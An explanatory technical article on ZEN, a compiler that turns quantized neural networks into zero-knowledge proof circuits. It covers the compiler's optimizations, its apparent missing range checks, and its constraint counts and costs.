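# ZEN: a compiler for zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference

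## What ZEN proves, and to whom

ZEN is a compiler for zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. ZEN takes a network trained in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and turns it into equations. The network's owner can use them to prove that a prediction came from a particular set of hidden weights, or that those weights reach a certain accuracy on a test set. Boyuan Feng, Lianke Qin, Zhenfei Zhang, Yufei Ding and Shumo Chu released ZEN in 2021 on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server. Later papers cite it under two titles, "An Optimizing Compiler for Verifiable, Zero-Knowledge Neural Network Inferences" and "Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks". Feng's doctoral dissertation at UC Santa Barbara, *System for Efficient Big Data Analytics*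 (2022), has a full chapter on ZEN.

Companies that sell machine learning predictions keep their models' weights secret, often after spending millions of dollars on training, so customers can't see what computed the answers they receive. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that such a provider may be lazy and return random predictions, may be dishonest, or may have a bug in its serving code. *KBF* (2026) describes how relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models, can profit by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one.

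Auditors can look for such substitution by sending prompts and studying the replies, but these statistical tests sometimes flag honest providers and miss dishonest ones. In *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit counts as valid if it flags an honest provider at most 10% of the time, and the hard case is a provider that cheats on only a small share of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this practice "dilution". A cryptographic proof instead applies to a single answer, and a false proof passes only with negligible probability. Kang and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, by contrast, lets a server compute on data it cannot read but does not show that the server ran the right computation.

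### Equations, commitments and the setup

In ZEN, the model's owner is the prover, the party that makes a proof. The verifier, the party that checks it, can be a customer, a regulator or anyone else with the public verification key. ZEN uses zk-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that the verifier can check without further exchange with the prover. A customer can therefore store a proof or pass it on to someone who took no part in the original transaction.

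Such a proof requires the network to be written as equations over a finite field. The field here is the integers modulo a prime about 254 bits long, so sums and products wrap around when they reach the prime. ZEN compiles the network to a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), a list of constraints of the form (weighted sum) × (weighted sum) = (weighted sum).

A tiny network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, two weights w₁ and w₂, and a bias b might compute y = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)². If the weights and inputs are all secret, the prover introduces two helper values, p₁ and p₂, and needs three constraints. The right-hand column uses weights 3 and 5, inputs 2 and 4, and bias 1.

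| Constraint | With numbers |
|---|---|
| (w₁) × (x₁) = (p₁) | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| (w₂) × (x₂) = (p₂) | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| (p₁ + p₂ + b) × (p₁ + p₂ + b) = (y) | 27 × 27 = 729 |

The two additions did not need separate constraints, because each of the three places in a constraint can hold a sum. *Bionetta* (2025), a later system built on the same format, writes the whole list of constraints as Lz ⊙ Rz = Oz. Here z is the vector of all values and starts with the constant 1. The matrices L, R and O hold the coefficients of the weighted sums, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Adding a term to a sum only changes a coefficient in an existing row.

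Multiplying by a known constant needs no constraint, for the same reason. If the weights in the example were public, the circuit (the fixed list of equations) could contain the numbers 3, 5 and 1, and one constraint would be enough: (3x₁ + 5x₂ + 1) × (3x₁ + 5x₂ + 1) = (y). *Bionetta* builds its weights into the circuit to save constraints in this way. ZEN has to keep them secret, so every product of a weight and an input value needs a constraint, and a plain dot product of length n needs n.

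The three constraints don't fix which weights the prover must use, so a prover could choose w₁, w₂ and b afterwards to produce many different outputs. ZEN prevents this with a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner computes it from the weights and a random number. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, so that the owner cannot later open it to different weights. The circuit then recomputes the commitment from the secret weights and compares it with the published value. Without that step, an owner could commit to one model and compute with another. Feng names the Pedersen commitment for this purpose in the background section, but the implementation uses Poseidon, a hash function designed to need few constraints inside such circuits.

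A commitment is far shorter than a network, so a great many sets of weights share each possible commitment. Proving only that matching weights exist would therefore show very little. This makes soundness too weak on its own, because it only ensures that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted except with negligible probability. ZEN relies on knowledge soundness, which means that whoever produces an accepted proof must know weights that fit both the commitment and the result.

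ZEN uses the Groth16 proof system, which Groth published in 2016 in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*. A Groth16 proof consists of three elements of elliptic-curve groups, and the verifier checks one equation. With ZEN's choice of curve, the proof takes 192 bytes, whatever the size of the network.

Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit, so a network with an extra layer needs a new setup because its equations are different. The setup produces a trapdoor and a common reference string, the public data from which the prover and verifier take their keys. Anyone who holds the trapdoor can produce an acceptable proof without knowing any secret input. The definition of zero knowledge uses this fact, since a proof that someone could have made without the secret cannot leak it. But whoever runs the setup must destroy the trapdoor so that no one can use it to forge proofs.

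Feng allows a trusted third party to run the setup, or several parties to run it jointly through a multiparty protocol. If the proofs only need to convince one verifier, that verifier can run the setup itself. Others then have little reason to trust the proofs, since this verifier could have forged them.

### The two schemes

ZENacc proves an accuracy score. It runs as follows, with Q standing for the integer version of the network that ZEN actually puts into equations:

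1. The setup gives the owner a proving key and the verifier a verification key.
2. The owner draws a random number r and publishes the commitment cm = COMM(r, Q).
3. The verifier sends a test set D = {a₁, …, aₙ} with labels T = {t₁, …, tₙ}.
4. The owner runs Q on every example, counts the answers that agree with the labels, and returns this count, accu, with a proof.
5. The verifier checks the proof against cm, D, T and accu.

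If the check passes, the owner knows a network that opens cm and gets exactly accu of the n examples right. Feng also defines a version for face recognition, in which the network turns each image into a vector and the circuit tests whether that vector's distance from a reference vector is below an agreed threshold. Both versions cover n runs of the network, so proving either takes much more computation than proving one prediction.

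The commitment has to come before the test data because an owner who saw the data first could fit a model to it. A network that had memorized the n labels would score 100%, and the proof of that score would be valid. Once cm is published, the owner can only report the fixed model's accuracy. This protection depends on the data being new to the owner. ZEN also lets the verifier use a public test set, which the owner may have trained on before committing.

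An owner who dislikes the score can also drop out, commit to another model and try again under a new name. ZENacc has no rule against this. In the accuracy protocol of Kang and colleagues, the provider must put up a large stake for each model it enters, which is meant to stop one party from posing as many providers. The provider may still drop out after seeing the test set, and the customer then loses part of a deposit. A provider that continues but misses the accuracy target forfeits a deposit of its own to the customer. The customer also commits to the test set at the start, so neither side can adapt to the other.

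ZENinfer proves a single prediction. The owner receives an input a, computes the output yₐ, and publishes the model commitment cm, a separate commitment cmₐ to the input, the output, and a proof that the committed network maps the committed input to yₐ. The verifier checks the proof using these and the verification key. The prediction is linked to the earlier accuracy score only if both use the same cm, so the verifier has to compare the two cm values. Feng's formal definition makes the commitment inside the proving step with a fresh random number, but his description of the workflow has the owner reuse the model it committed to at the start, and the link to the accuracy score depends on that reuse.

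A customer does not need a proof of every prediction. In the serving protocol of Kang and colleagues, the provider hands over a batch of predictions without proofs, and the customer then contests some of them. They calculate that, at 95% confidence, 72 randomly chosen predictions are enough to bound the share of tampered predictions at 5%, and 366 are enough to bound it at 1%. The provider must not know in advance which predictions the customer will pick.

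### Who sees what

| | Model owner | User | Third-party verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | no | no |
| Architecture | yes | yes | yes |
| Test set and labels (ZENacc) | yes | if checking the score | yes |
| Input (ZENinfer) | yes | yes | commitment only |
| Prediction | yes | yes | yes |

Only the owner knows the weights, apart from whatever an observer can infer from the outputs. The architecture is not secret, because the number, type and size of the layers determine the equations, and the public keys are specific to those equations. A later paper, *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025), describes earlier systems as dependent on knowledge of the architecture and proposes one that conceals it.

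Feng also promises privacy for the user's input, but ZENinfer hides it only from third parties. To make the proof, the network's owner runs it on the unencrypted input, and so sees everything the user sends. One of Feng's examples is a patient who wants to show someone a diagnosis from an AI doctor without disclosing the medical data behind it. ZENinfer fits that case only if the patient is willing to let the company running the AI have the data.

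The verification algorithm takes only the commitment cmₐ and never a itself, which agrees with the promise in the text. The formal definition adds to the confusion by introducing a as a "public input", but "public" is probably a slip, and the algorithm is the better guide to what the scheme does. A user who wants to be sure that cmₐ commits to the input they sent also needs the random number used to make it, or has to make the commitment themselves.

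ZENacc does not keep the test data private. The verifier sends it to the owner, and anyone who checks the proof later also needs it. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case with a design that combines zk-SNARKs with homomorphic encryption and lets several testers contribute private data.

### What an accuracy proof leaves open

An accuracy proof covers only one finite list of examples. It supports a claim about other data only if the verifier drew enough examples at random from the kind of data the model will be used on. Kang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a score on N examples overstates the true accuracy by more than ε at exp(−2Nε²). At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 600 examples, and a margin of one point requires 14,979. Feng measured ZENacc on test sets of 100 images, for which the same formula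 gives a margin of about 12 points. The bound no longer applies if the model is later used on a different kind of data.

The circuit compares predictions with the labels it receives, so a correct prediction counts as an error if its label is wrong. Someone who reads the proof afterwards must also trust whoever chose the test set, since an owner and a friendly verifier could agree on easy examples. To confirm that the commitment came first, this reader needs a timestamp or a trusted witness in addition to the proof.

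The statement ZEN proves does not cover how the owner trained the model. The training data could be stolen without affecting the score or the proof. The network could also contain a backdoor that makes it fail on inputs with a certain mark, and neither would change as long as no such input is in the test set. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) likewise notes in a footnote that its system catches incorrect computation of the model but cannot catch the model's own mistakes.

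### Predecessors and successor

*SafetyNets* was an early system for checking a neural network run by an untrusted server. The client and server exchange several rounds of messages, and the server does less than 5% extra work. But the client has to know the weights, and the hidden layers can only use squaring as their nonlinear function, not the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. vCNN, by Lee and colleagues in 2020, hides the model. According to *Trust the Process* (2024), it uses one kind of proof for convolutions, another for pooling and ReLU, and a third component to join the layers. Feng argues for ZEN over vCNN because plain R1CS works with many existing proof systems, ZEN's savings extend beyond convolutions, and vCNN has no accuracy proof. zkCNN, from 2021, gains speed but requires the prover and verifier to interact.

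ZEN's successor, *ZENO* by Feng, Wang and colleagues, uses information about which values are private to shrink the circuits further. According to its code repository, daces-group's *ZENO*, the paper appeared in 2024 at ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference, and the software is an unaudited research prototype.

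## Turning a neural network into integer equations

A network trained in PyTorch computes with floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. A finite field contains only whole numbers, and a constraint can only add and multiply them. To add two floating-point numbers, a circuit needs separate constraints to line up the exponents, shift the digits, and then round and normalize the result.

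Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimated that proving the seven large matrix multiplications in one of the 48 blocks of the language model Qwen2.5-14B would take 33.87 hours in floating point for one token of input (a word or part of a word). With integers it took 95.46 seconds. The ratio of nearly 1,300 is only a rough guide, because the floating-point figure is extrapolated from eight output columns per matrix and comes from different proof software.

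Negative numbers are a smaller problem. In a field with prime p, the number p − 3 stands for −3, and addition and multiplication still work. For example, twice p − 3 wraps around to p − 6, which stands for −6. But the field has no order, so no constraint can directly test whether a value is negative. The usual test is bit decomposition, in which the prover supplies the value's binary digits and proves that they are correct. This takes 632 constraints for a full field element in the software that ZEN builds on.

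Division fails in a different way. In the field, 7 divided by 2 is the number that gives 7 when doubled. That number is (p + 7)/2, an enormous integer, rather than 3 or 3.5. Ordinary division with rounding therefore also seems to need the binary digits.

### The baseline quantization

ZEN avoids floating point by quantization, which replaces each real number with an integer Q from 0 to 255. The real number is s(Q − z), where s is a scale and z, the zero point, is the integer that represents zero. For each layer, ZEN measures the range (a, b) of the values, sets s = (b − a)/256 and fixes z at 128. It must choose s and z before it receives the input, because the equations cannot change from one input to the next. Yoon and colleagues call this property static compilability.

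Most layers multiply a matrix of weights W by inputs X to get outputs Y. For one output with n inputs, putting the quantized forms into Y = WX gives

sY(QY − zY) = sW·sX·Σ(QW − zW)(QX − zX).

The scales are still fractions. ZEN combines them into one integer, M = ⌊2ᵏ·sW·sX/sY⌋, with k = 22, and divides by 2ᵏ at the end:

QY − zY = M·Σ(QW − zW)(QX − zX)/2ᵏ.

ZEN-vanilla, the baseline version of ZEN, implements this formula without further optimization. It uses bit decomposition to check the signs of the differences QW − zW and QX − zX. To divide each output's total by 2ᵏ, it decomposes the total into bits, drops the lowest k and recombines the rest.

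### Sign-bit grouping

ZEN's first optimization gets rid of the sign checks. Multiplying out the sum gives four terms:

Σ(QW − zW)(QX − zX) = G1 − G2 − G3 + n·zW·zX,

where G1 = ΣQW·QX, G2 = zX·ΣQW and G3 = zW·ΣQX. None of the four is negative, but their total still can be. ZEN therefore moves the output's zero point inside the bracket as M' = ⌊zY·2ᵏ/M⌋, and adds all the positive terms before it subtracts anything:

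QY = M(G1 + n·zW·zX + M' − G2 − G3)/2ᵏ.

G1 needs one constraint per product. G2 and G3 are sums multiplied by the constant 128, so they need none. ZEN reports a saving of O(mn log p) constraints for a layer with m outputs, roughly one bit decomposition per weight.

The baseline probably did not need those sign checks. Field arithmetic gives the correct total even when factors are negative, and the sign matters only when the circuit has to divide or compare. Kang and colleagues use a dot-product equation that multiplies (x − z) by w directly, with no sign checks. Some of ZEN's measured advantage over ZEN-vanilla therefore comes from the extra work these checks add to the baseline. The grouping also leaves G1 as a dot product of unsigned 8-bit integers, which ZEN's packing method requires.

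### Remainder-based verification

The second optimization removes the bit decomposition used for division. The prover does the division outside the circuit and supplies both the quotient QY and the remainder R. The circuit only has to multiply back:

QY·2ᵏ + R = M(G1 + n·zW·zX + M' − G2 − G3).

For example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 with scale 0.25 are quantized to 129 and 131, and inputs of −0.125 and 0.5 with scale 0.125 are quantized to 127 and 132. With an output scale of 0.04, M is 3,276,800.

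| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 129·127 + 131·132 | 33,675 |
| n·zW·zX | 2·128·128 | 32,768 |
| M' | ⌊128·2²²/3,276,800⌋ | 163 |
| G2 | 128·(129 + 131) | 33,280 |
| G3 | 128·(127 + 132) | 33,152 |
| Bracket | 33,675 + 32,768 + 163 − 33,280 − 33,152 | 174 |

M times 174 is 570,163,200. Dividing by 2²² gives QY = 135 and R = 3,932,160.

The baseline formula gives 136 for the same numbers. The difference arises because ZEN rounds M' down from 163.84 to 163. As long as M is smaller than 2ᵏ, this rounding can lower a result by at most one step. The ZEN paper calls the optimization lossless and reports the same accuracy as the baseline. The accuracy can be the same because a shift of one step seldom changes the predicted class, but the intermediate values are not always identical. Adding zY·2ᵏ after the multiplication would give 136 here, and it would add no constraints because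 it is a constant.

### ReLU and pooling

Since 128 stands for zero, quantized ReLU is max(Q, 128), which ZEN can compute without converting back to real numbers.

Pooling layers shrink an image by reducing each small block of values to one. Average pooling takes the mean, which is another division, and ZEN handles it the same way as the first. For an r × r block, the prover supplies the mean q, rounded down, and a remainder γ, and the circuit checks that q·r² + γ equals the sum of the block. For example, the values 130, 133, 128 and 140 in a 2 × 2 block sum to 531, so q is 132 and γ is 3.

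Many image networks use max pooling instead, which keeps the largest value in each block and so requires comparisons. ZEN's designers count 4,704 comparisons in the first pooling layer of a small version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network. These comparisons would need 8.9 million constraints with their software's standard comparison routine, while average pooling needs 1,176. Max pooling improved accuracy by only 0.46% in their tests, so ZEN uses average pooling.

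### The missing bound on the remainder

The division equation fixes QY only if the circuit also proves that R lies between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1. In the example above, the incorrect pair QY = 100 and R = 150,732,800 also satisfies the equation. ZEN-vanilla's bit decomposition ruled this out as a side effect, because it determined which bits belonged to the remainder.

QY needs a bound too, because the equation holds only modulo p. Without one, a prover could choose R = 3,932,159, which is within the permitted range but one too low. Some field element QY would still satisfy the equation, though it would be far too large to be an 8-bit value.

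ZEN's published description does not mention either check, and its constraint counts seem too low to include them. Average pooling has 1,176 outputs and uses 1,176 constraints, so each output has only the equation. In a larger LeNet, the new division method reduces the number of constraints for average pooling by a factor of 633, as would happen if a 632-constraint bit decomposition were removed and one equation remained. The method also removes 20,547,584 constraints from that network's convolutions and 87,216 from its fully connected layers. These numbers are exactly 32,512 and 138 times 632, which suggests that the method removes a whole bit decomposition for each output and adds no smaller check in its place.

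The ReLU circuits look too small as well. The same network uses 97,920 constraints for ReLU, about three per value. Three constraints can show that an output is either Q or 128, but using bit decomposition to prove which of the two is larger takes at least one constraint per bit.

These counts come from circuits that ZEN's designers measured, so the gap is probably in the circuits as well as the text. The public code may still contain checks that the description leaves out.

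If the circuits match the description, an owner could forge results without breaking Groth16, which guarantees only that the prover knows values satisfying the equations. The owner could choose R freely in the last layer to give any class the highest score, and so prove a false prediction with the committed weights. In ZENacc the owner also receives the correct labels and could use them to prove perfect accuracy for a useless model.

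Auditors have found similar mistakes in software unrelated to machine learning. Zellic's *Unconstrained arithmetic operations* reports that the division functions in Brevis, a toolkit for writing zero-knowledge circuits, are missing constraints, and rates the flaw critical. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block and Delta Layers* includes a high-severity finding about a division routine that allows the remainder to equal the divisor, so 12 divided by 4 could be 2 with remainder 4.

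### What the repair costs

*JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses the same kind of division. The tool writes a product ab as αq + r, where α is a power of two, and proves both bounds, one on the remainder r and one on the quotient q. For negative products, it first adds a constant large enough to make the quotient non-negative, then subtracts it afterwards. M' has the same purpose in ZEN. The paper cites ZEN as an early system and criticizes its proving time, but does not discuss its division step.

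JSTprove checks the range of a short number by decomposing it into bits. The prover supplies the bits, and the circuit checks for each bit d that d(d − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. One more equation checks that the bits encode the number. In ZEN, this method would take 23 constraints for a 22-bit R and nine for an 8-bit QY, or 32 per output instead of the 632 that ZEN removed. An average-pooling output would need 12, because the remainder of a 2 × 2 block has only two bits.

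In the larger LeNet, these checks would add about 1.1 million constraints to the 5.4 million that ZEN's layers need after all optimizations. The total would still be about 13 times smaller than ZEN-vanilla's, compared with about 16 times without the checks. The checks would also provide the comparison that ReLU needs, with few extra constraints, because the top bit of an 8-bit QY is 1 exactly when QY is at least 128. Gold and colleagues reuse a top bit in the same way.

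Short range checks also greatly reduce the number of constraints needed for max pooling. To prove that x is the maximum of a and b, JSTprove shows that x − a and x − b are both non-negative and that (x − a)(x − b) = 0. Applying this method to four 8-bit values takes about 39 constraints. ZEN's designers calculated 8.9 million constraints for the pooling layer, which would need about 46,000 with this method.

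JSTprove's circuits are large because it rescales every product separately, whereas ZEN sums a whole dot product and rescales once. JSTprove's circuit for a convolutional network with 405,738 parameters had 5.4 million constraints. Proving took 14.7 seconds on a laptop, after almost four minutes of compilation.

### Lookup tables

Systems built on halo2, a newer proof system, can replace bit-by-bit checks with lookup tables, which plain R1CS does not support. The table lists every permitted value, or every permitted pair of input and output, and the prover shows that its values appear in one of the rows. For a range check, the table contains the integers from 0 to N − 1.

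Kang and colleagues used a separate equation for the division, then one table to apply ReLU and clip the result to between 0 and 255. They gave all layers the same divisor so that the layers could share the table. Clipping lets an honest owner prove a prediction even when some value falls outside the expected range. ZEN's equation has no clipping step, so such a proof would be impossible if its circuit enforced an 8-bit bound.

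Larger tables take more memory and time. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson) shrinks them by narrowing the range of values that a network's layers produce. Combined with setting many weights to zero, this cut the prover's memory use by 67% and proving time by 46%, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Which checks can go

A circuit can also contain more range checks than it needs. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines ezkl and zkml, two tools that compile networks for halo2. Both generate the checks for each operation separately, even when a neighboring layer already guarantees the same bound. For example, if one check limits a value to between 0 and 100 and the next layer limits it to between 0 and 50, the first check is redundant.

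Removing such checks one at a time can let invalid values pass. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Either check follows from the other and the equation, but if both are removed, x = −5 and y = 15 would pass. Xue and colleagues therefore record how the circuit establishes each bound, and remove a check only if the bound still follows from the remaining constraints without circular reasoning.

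Their tool removed between 3.2% and 24.9% of the constraints from ezkl's circuits and between 22.3% and 48.7% from zkml's. Proving time fell by a third on average and by 72.8% in the best case. In a separate comparison, earlier optimizers, which look for duplicate or algebraically simplifiable constraints, removed at most 0.4%. That comparison used circomlib-ml, a library of R1CS circuits for neural networks. Its circuits were not sound, so Xue and colleagues first had to add the missing checks.

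By this standard, ZEN could not leave out the bound on R, because each remainder appears in only one equation and no other part of the circuit can enforce its range.

### How many bits a network needs

ZEN uses 8 bits for weights and for activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. This works for its small image networks but not for most language models. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose by no more than about 20% with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but it rose more than tenfold in most models with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Most of the models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits.

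Lookup tables caused even larger errors in some models. Some layers of Qwen2.5-7B divide values by their root mean square, using a table for the inverse square root. At one of these layers, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the entries of a 16-bit table were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. With 16-bit tables throughout, the model's perplexity rose roughly 1,500-fold. Increasing only the inverse square root tables to 24 bits brought it back to normal.

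More precision does not always make proofs slower. When Yoon and colleagues varied the weights and activations of three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, between 8 and 16 bits, proving time hardly changed. They used DeepProve, a proof system that needs the same number of operations at each of these widths as long as the results fit into its field. Proving the smallest GPT-2 took between 102 and 105 seconds with 8-bit or 16-bit tables for two of its functions, but 266 seconds with 24-bit tables. In ZEN, wider integers would make proving slower, because fewer of them fit into one field element when ZEN packs several dot products together.

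## Packing dot products, and what a ZEN proof costs

Dot products make up about 99% of the computation in the LeNet networks profiled for ZEN. After quantization, each multiplication in a dot product takes one constraint, which multiplies two field elements of about 254 bits even though the weight and the input need only 8 bits each. ZEN's third optimization, stranded encoding, uses the unused bits to compute up to four dot products together.

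### Stranded encoding

The simplest way to pack numbers is to combine neighboring entries of the same vector, but with longer vectors this adds more work than it saves. For example, A = (3, 5) and B = (2, 4) have the dot product 3·2 + 5·4 = 26. With three decimal digits for each entry, A becomes 5,003 and B becomes 4,002, and their product is 20,022,006. The 6 and the 20 appear at opposite ends of this number, with an unwanted 22 (3·4 + 5·2) between them. The circuit would have to extract the 6 and the 20 by bit decomposition and then add them. With longer vectors, it would have to extract every product separately.

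Stranded encoding combines entries of different vectors, so the circuit can add up whole dot products before it extracts anything. Suppose the circuit must also compute the dot product of C = (1, 6) and D = (7, 2), which is 19. ZEN multiplies each entry of C by a spacing δ, here 1,000, and adds the result to the matching entry of A. It packs D with B in the same way.

| Position | A and C | B and D | Product |
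|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 1·1,000 = 1,003 | 2 + 7·1,000 = 7,002 | 7,023,006 |
| 2 | 5 + 6·1,000 = 6,005 | 4 + 2·1,000 = 2,004 | 12,034,020 |
| Sum | | | 19,057,026 |

The last three digits of the sum give A·B = 26, and the leading digits give C·D = 19. The 57 in the middle is the mixed term A·D + C·B, which the circuit discards. Packing needs no constraints because δ is a constant. The circuit performs two multiplications instead of four, and it extracts results only once, however long the vectors are. In ZEN, δ is a power of two, so the circuit can extract the results from the sum's binary digits.

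ZEN gives a third pair of vectors, E and F, the factor δ³, because with δ² their mixed terms with A and B would fall at δ², where C·D already is. In general, a pair with exponent φ has its dot product at exponent 2φ, and two pairs with exponents φ and φ′ have their mixed terms at φ + φ′. Each dot product has its own position as long as no exponent is the average of two others. The most compact choices are {0, 1} for two dot products, {0, 1, 3} for three and {0, 1, 3, 4} for four.

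The largest exponent determines how many slots the field element must hold: three for two dot products, seven for three and nine for four. A dot product of n pairs of 8-bit numbers needs about 16 + log₂ n bits. Packing four dot products leaves 28 bits per slot, enough for vectors of up to 4,096 entries, and packing three leaves 36 bits, enough for about a million entries. Five dot products don't fit, because each slot would be too small for even one product of two 8-bit numbers. ZEN lists 9 as the largest exponent for five, and although {0, 1, 3, 7, 8} reduces it to 8, that still requires 17 slots of only 14 bits each.

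### When packing saves constraints

Without packing, s dot products of length n take sn constraints. With packing, they take about n + 632, with one constraint for each position and the rest for one bit decomposition of the sum. Packing saves constraints when sn is greater than n + 632, which is true from n = 633 for two-way packing, 317 for three-way and 211 for four-way. ZEN's compiler leaves shorter vectors unpacked, packs four dot products at a time up to 4,096 entries, and packs three at a time beyond that.

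The saving approaches a factor of s only for long vectors. At 400 entries, four-way packing reduces 1,600 constraints to 1,032, a factor of 1.6. At 4,096 entries the factor is 3.5. In a test with vectors of 16,384 entries, three-way packing reduced the constraints by a factor of 2.8, close to the 2.9 that the formula predicts. Convolutions benefit less, because their dot products are usually shorter. ZEN reports factors of 1.6 to 2.2 for larger convolution layers, and the compiler did not pack the two smallest layers.

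### The spacing is one bit too small

The published definition sets δ = 2^(16 + log₂ n). This leaves enough room for a dot product, but a mixed term is the sum of two dot products and can be twice as large. If n is 2 and all entries are 255, δ is 131,072 and each dot product is 130,050. The mixed term is 260,100, so it overflows its slot and carries 1 into the next. The second result is then extracted as 130,051 instead of 130,050.

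This calculation uses the published definition, and the code may use a wider spacing. The error should be rare in ordinary networks, because it occurs only if the products in the mixed term average more than about 32,768. Weights that average 128 would give an average product of at most about 32,640, even if every input were 255. The error is never larger than 1. One more bit of spacing would prevent it, but would reduce the limit for four-way packing from 4,096 entries to 2,048.

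Packing also depends on every entry having at most 8 bits. In the decimal example, an entry of 1,000 in A would have the same effect as adding 1 to the matching entry of C. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so ZEN's missing bounds on those outputs matter here too. The secret weights need a bound as well, but the published description does not mention one.

### Measurements

The ZEN paper tests six small networks on three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, and ORL photographs of 40 people's faces. ShallowNet has two fully connected layers, and the other networks are versions of LeNet with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The tests ran on a rented Microsoft Azure server with 32 processor cores and 875 GiB of memory.

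| Network | Data | Operations (millions) | Accuracy before and after quantization | Proving time | Setup file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowNet | MNIST | 0.1 | 95.13%, 94.91% | 32 s | 0.5 GB |
| LeNet-small | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 55.76%, 55.35% | 42 s | 0.6 GB |
| LeNet-medium | CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 64.23%, 63.68% | 7 min | 3.7 GB |
| LeNet-Face-small | ORL | 2.9 | 84.3%, 84.0% | 5 min | 3.1 GB |
| LeNet-Face-medium | ORL | 32.8 | 88.6%, 88.2% | 38 min | 13.2 GB |
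| LeNet-Face-large | ORL | 127.5 | 91.6%, 92.1% | 4 h | 49.6 GB |

The proving times are for one image. The setup takes about as long as a proof, but the owner can reuse its result for any number of proofs with the same architecture. Quantization lowered accuracy by at most 0.55 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 scores are low because the LeNet networks were already weak in floating point.

For LeNet-medium, the designers also counted constraints after adding each optimization in turn (here in thousands):

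| Layers | ZEN-vanilla | With sign-bit grouping | With remainder-based verification | With stranded encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 69,693 | 28,630 | 8,083 | 5,195 |
| Fully connected | 394 | 220 | 132 | 55 |
| Average pooling | 14,925 | 4,983 | 8 | 8 |
| ReLU | 114 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 85,126 | 33,931 | 8,321 | 5,356 |

The two quantization steps reduce the total about tenfold, and stranded encoding then reduces it by another factor of about 1.6. So most of ZEN's advantage comes from removing the sign checks, which the baseline probably did not need, and from the division method, which lacks range checks as published.

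Proving time fell less than the number of constraints. The inference part of LeNet-medium's proof went from 1,267 seconds to 311, a factor of 4.1, while its constraints fell by a factor of almost 16. One reason is the time the software spends on linear combinations, the weighted sums inside constraints. When one sum contains another, the software has to substitute the inner sum's terms into the outer one. This step takes 12% of the proving time for ShallowNet and 39% for LeNet-Face-medium. The reported figure for LeNet-Face-large is 67%, but the percentages for that network add up to 107%. LeNet-Face-large has 93 times as many constraints as ShallowNet and takes 445 times as long to prove.

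### The cost of the commitment

ZEN's designers say that it reduces the number of constraints by a factor of 5.4 to 22.2, or 15.35 on average. These figures cover only the network's layers. Every proof must also recompute the Poseidon commitment to the weights, which costs the same in ZEN and ZEN-vanilla. Including it reduces the savings considerably:

| Network | Commitment (thousand constraints) | ZEN's layers (thousand constraints) | Published saving | Saving with commitment |
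|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowNet | 1,685 | 67 | 5.4× | 1.2× |
| LeNet-small | 1,281 | 772 | 21.8× | 8.8× |
| LeNet-medium | 7,421 | 5,375 | 15.8× | 7.2× |
| LeNet-Face-small | 7,279 | 2,585 | 22.2× | 6.6× |
| LeNet-Face-medium | 26,850 | 17,354 | 15.8× | 6.8× |
| LeNet-Face-large | 107,078 | 55,212 | 11.1× | 4.4× |

The commitment accounts for more than half of the constraints in all six networks, and for 96% in ShallowNet. A fully connected network uses each weight once per prediction, so ShallowNet's 102,000 operations correspond to roughly 102,000 weights. Committing to a weight therefore takes about 16 constraints, while using it takes less than one after packing. Convolutions use each weight many times, so the commitment is a smaller share of the total.

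The published speedups also exclude the commitment. ZEN reports that the time to prove LeNet-small's inference fell from 252 seconds to 23, a factor of 11. The complete proof takes 42 seconds, so the commitment probably adds about 19 seconds to both versions, which would make the whole proof about 6.5 times faster. ZEN lists a more efficient commitment as future work.

The problem persisted in later systems. In *Artemis*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found that checking commitments could take more than 90% of the prover's time for some models. Their method avoids recomputing the commitment inside the circuit by using a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover reveal a committed polynomial's value at a chosen point and prove that the value is correct. The prover uses this to link the weights in the circuit to the published commitment. For VGG, an image-recognition network, the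 method cut the overhead of the commitment checks from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. They warn that some faster methods leave out the random values that hide the weights, and so give up zero knowledge.

### Verification and accuracy proofs

ZEN reports verification times of 0.8 seconds for LeNet-small, 17 seconds for LeNet-Face-medium and 67 seconds for LeNet-Face-large, although it also states that verification takes a few seconds in all cases. Groth16 verification time should depend on the number of public values, not on the size of the network, and ZENinfer needs only a few public values, namely the two commitments and the output. The long times may mean that the circuits make many other values public, or that the measurements include some preparation.

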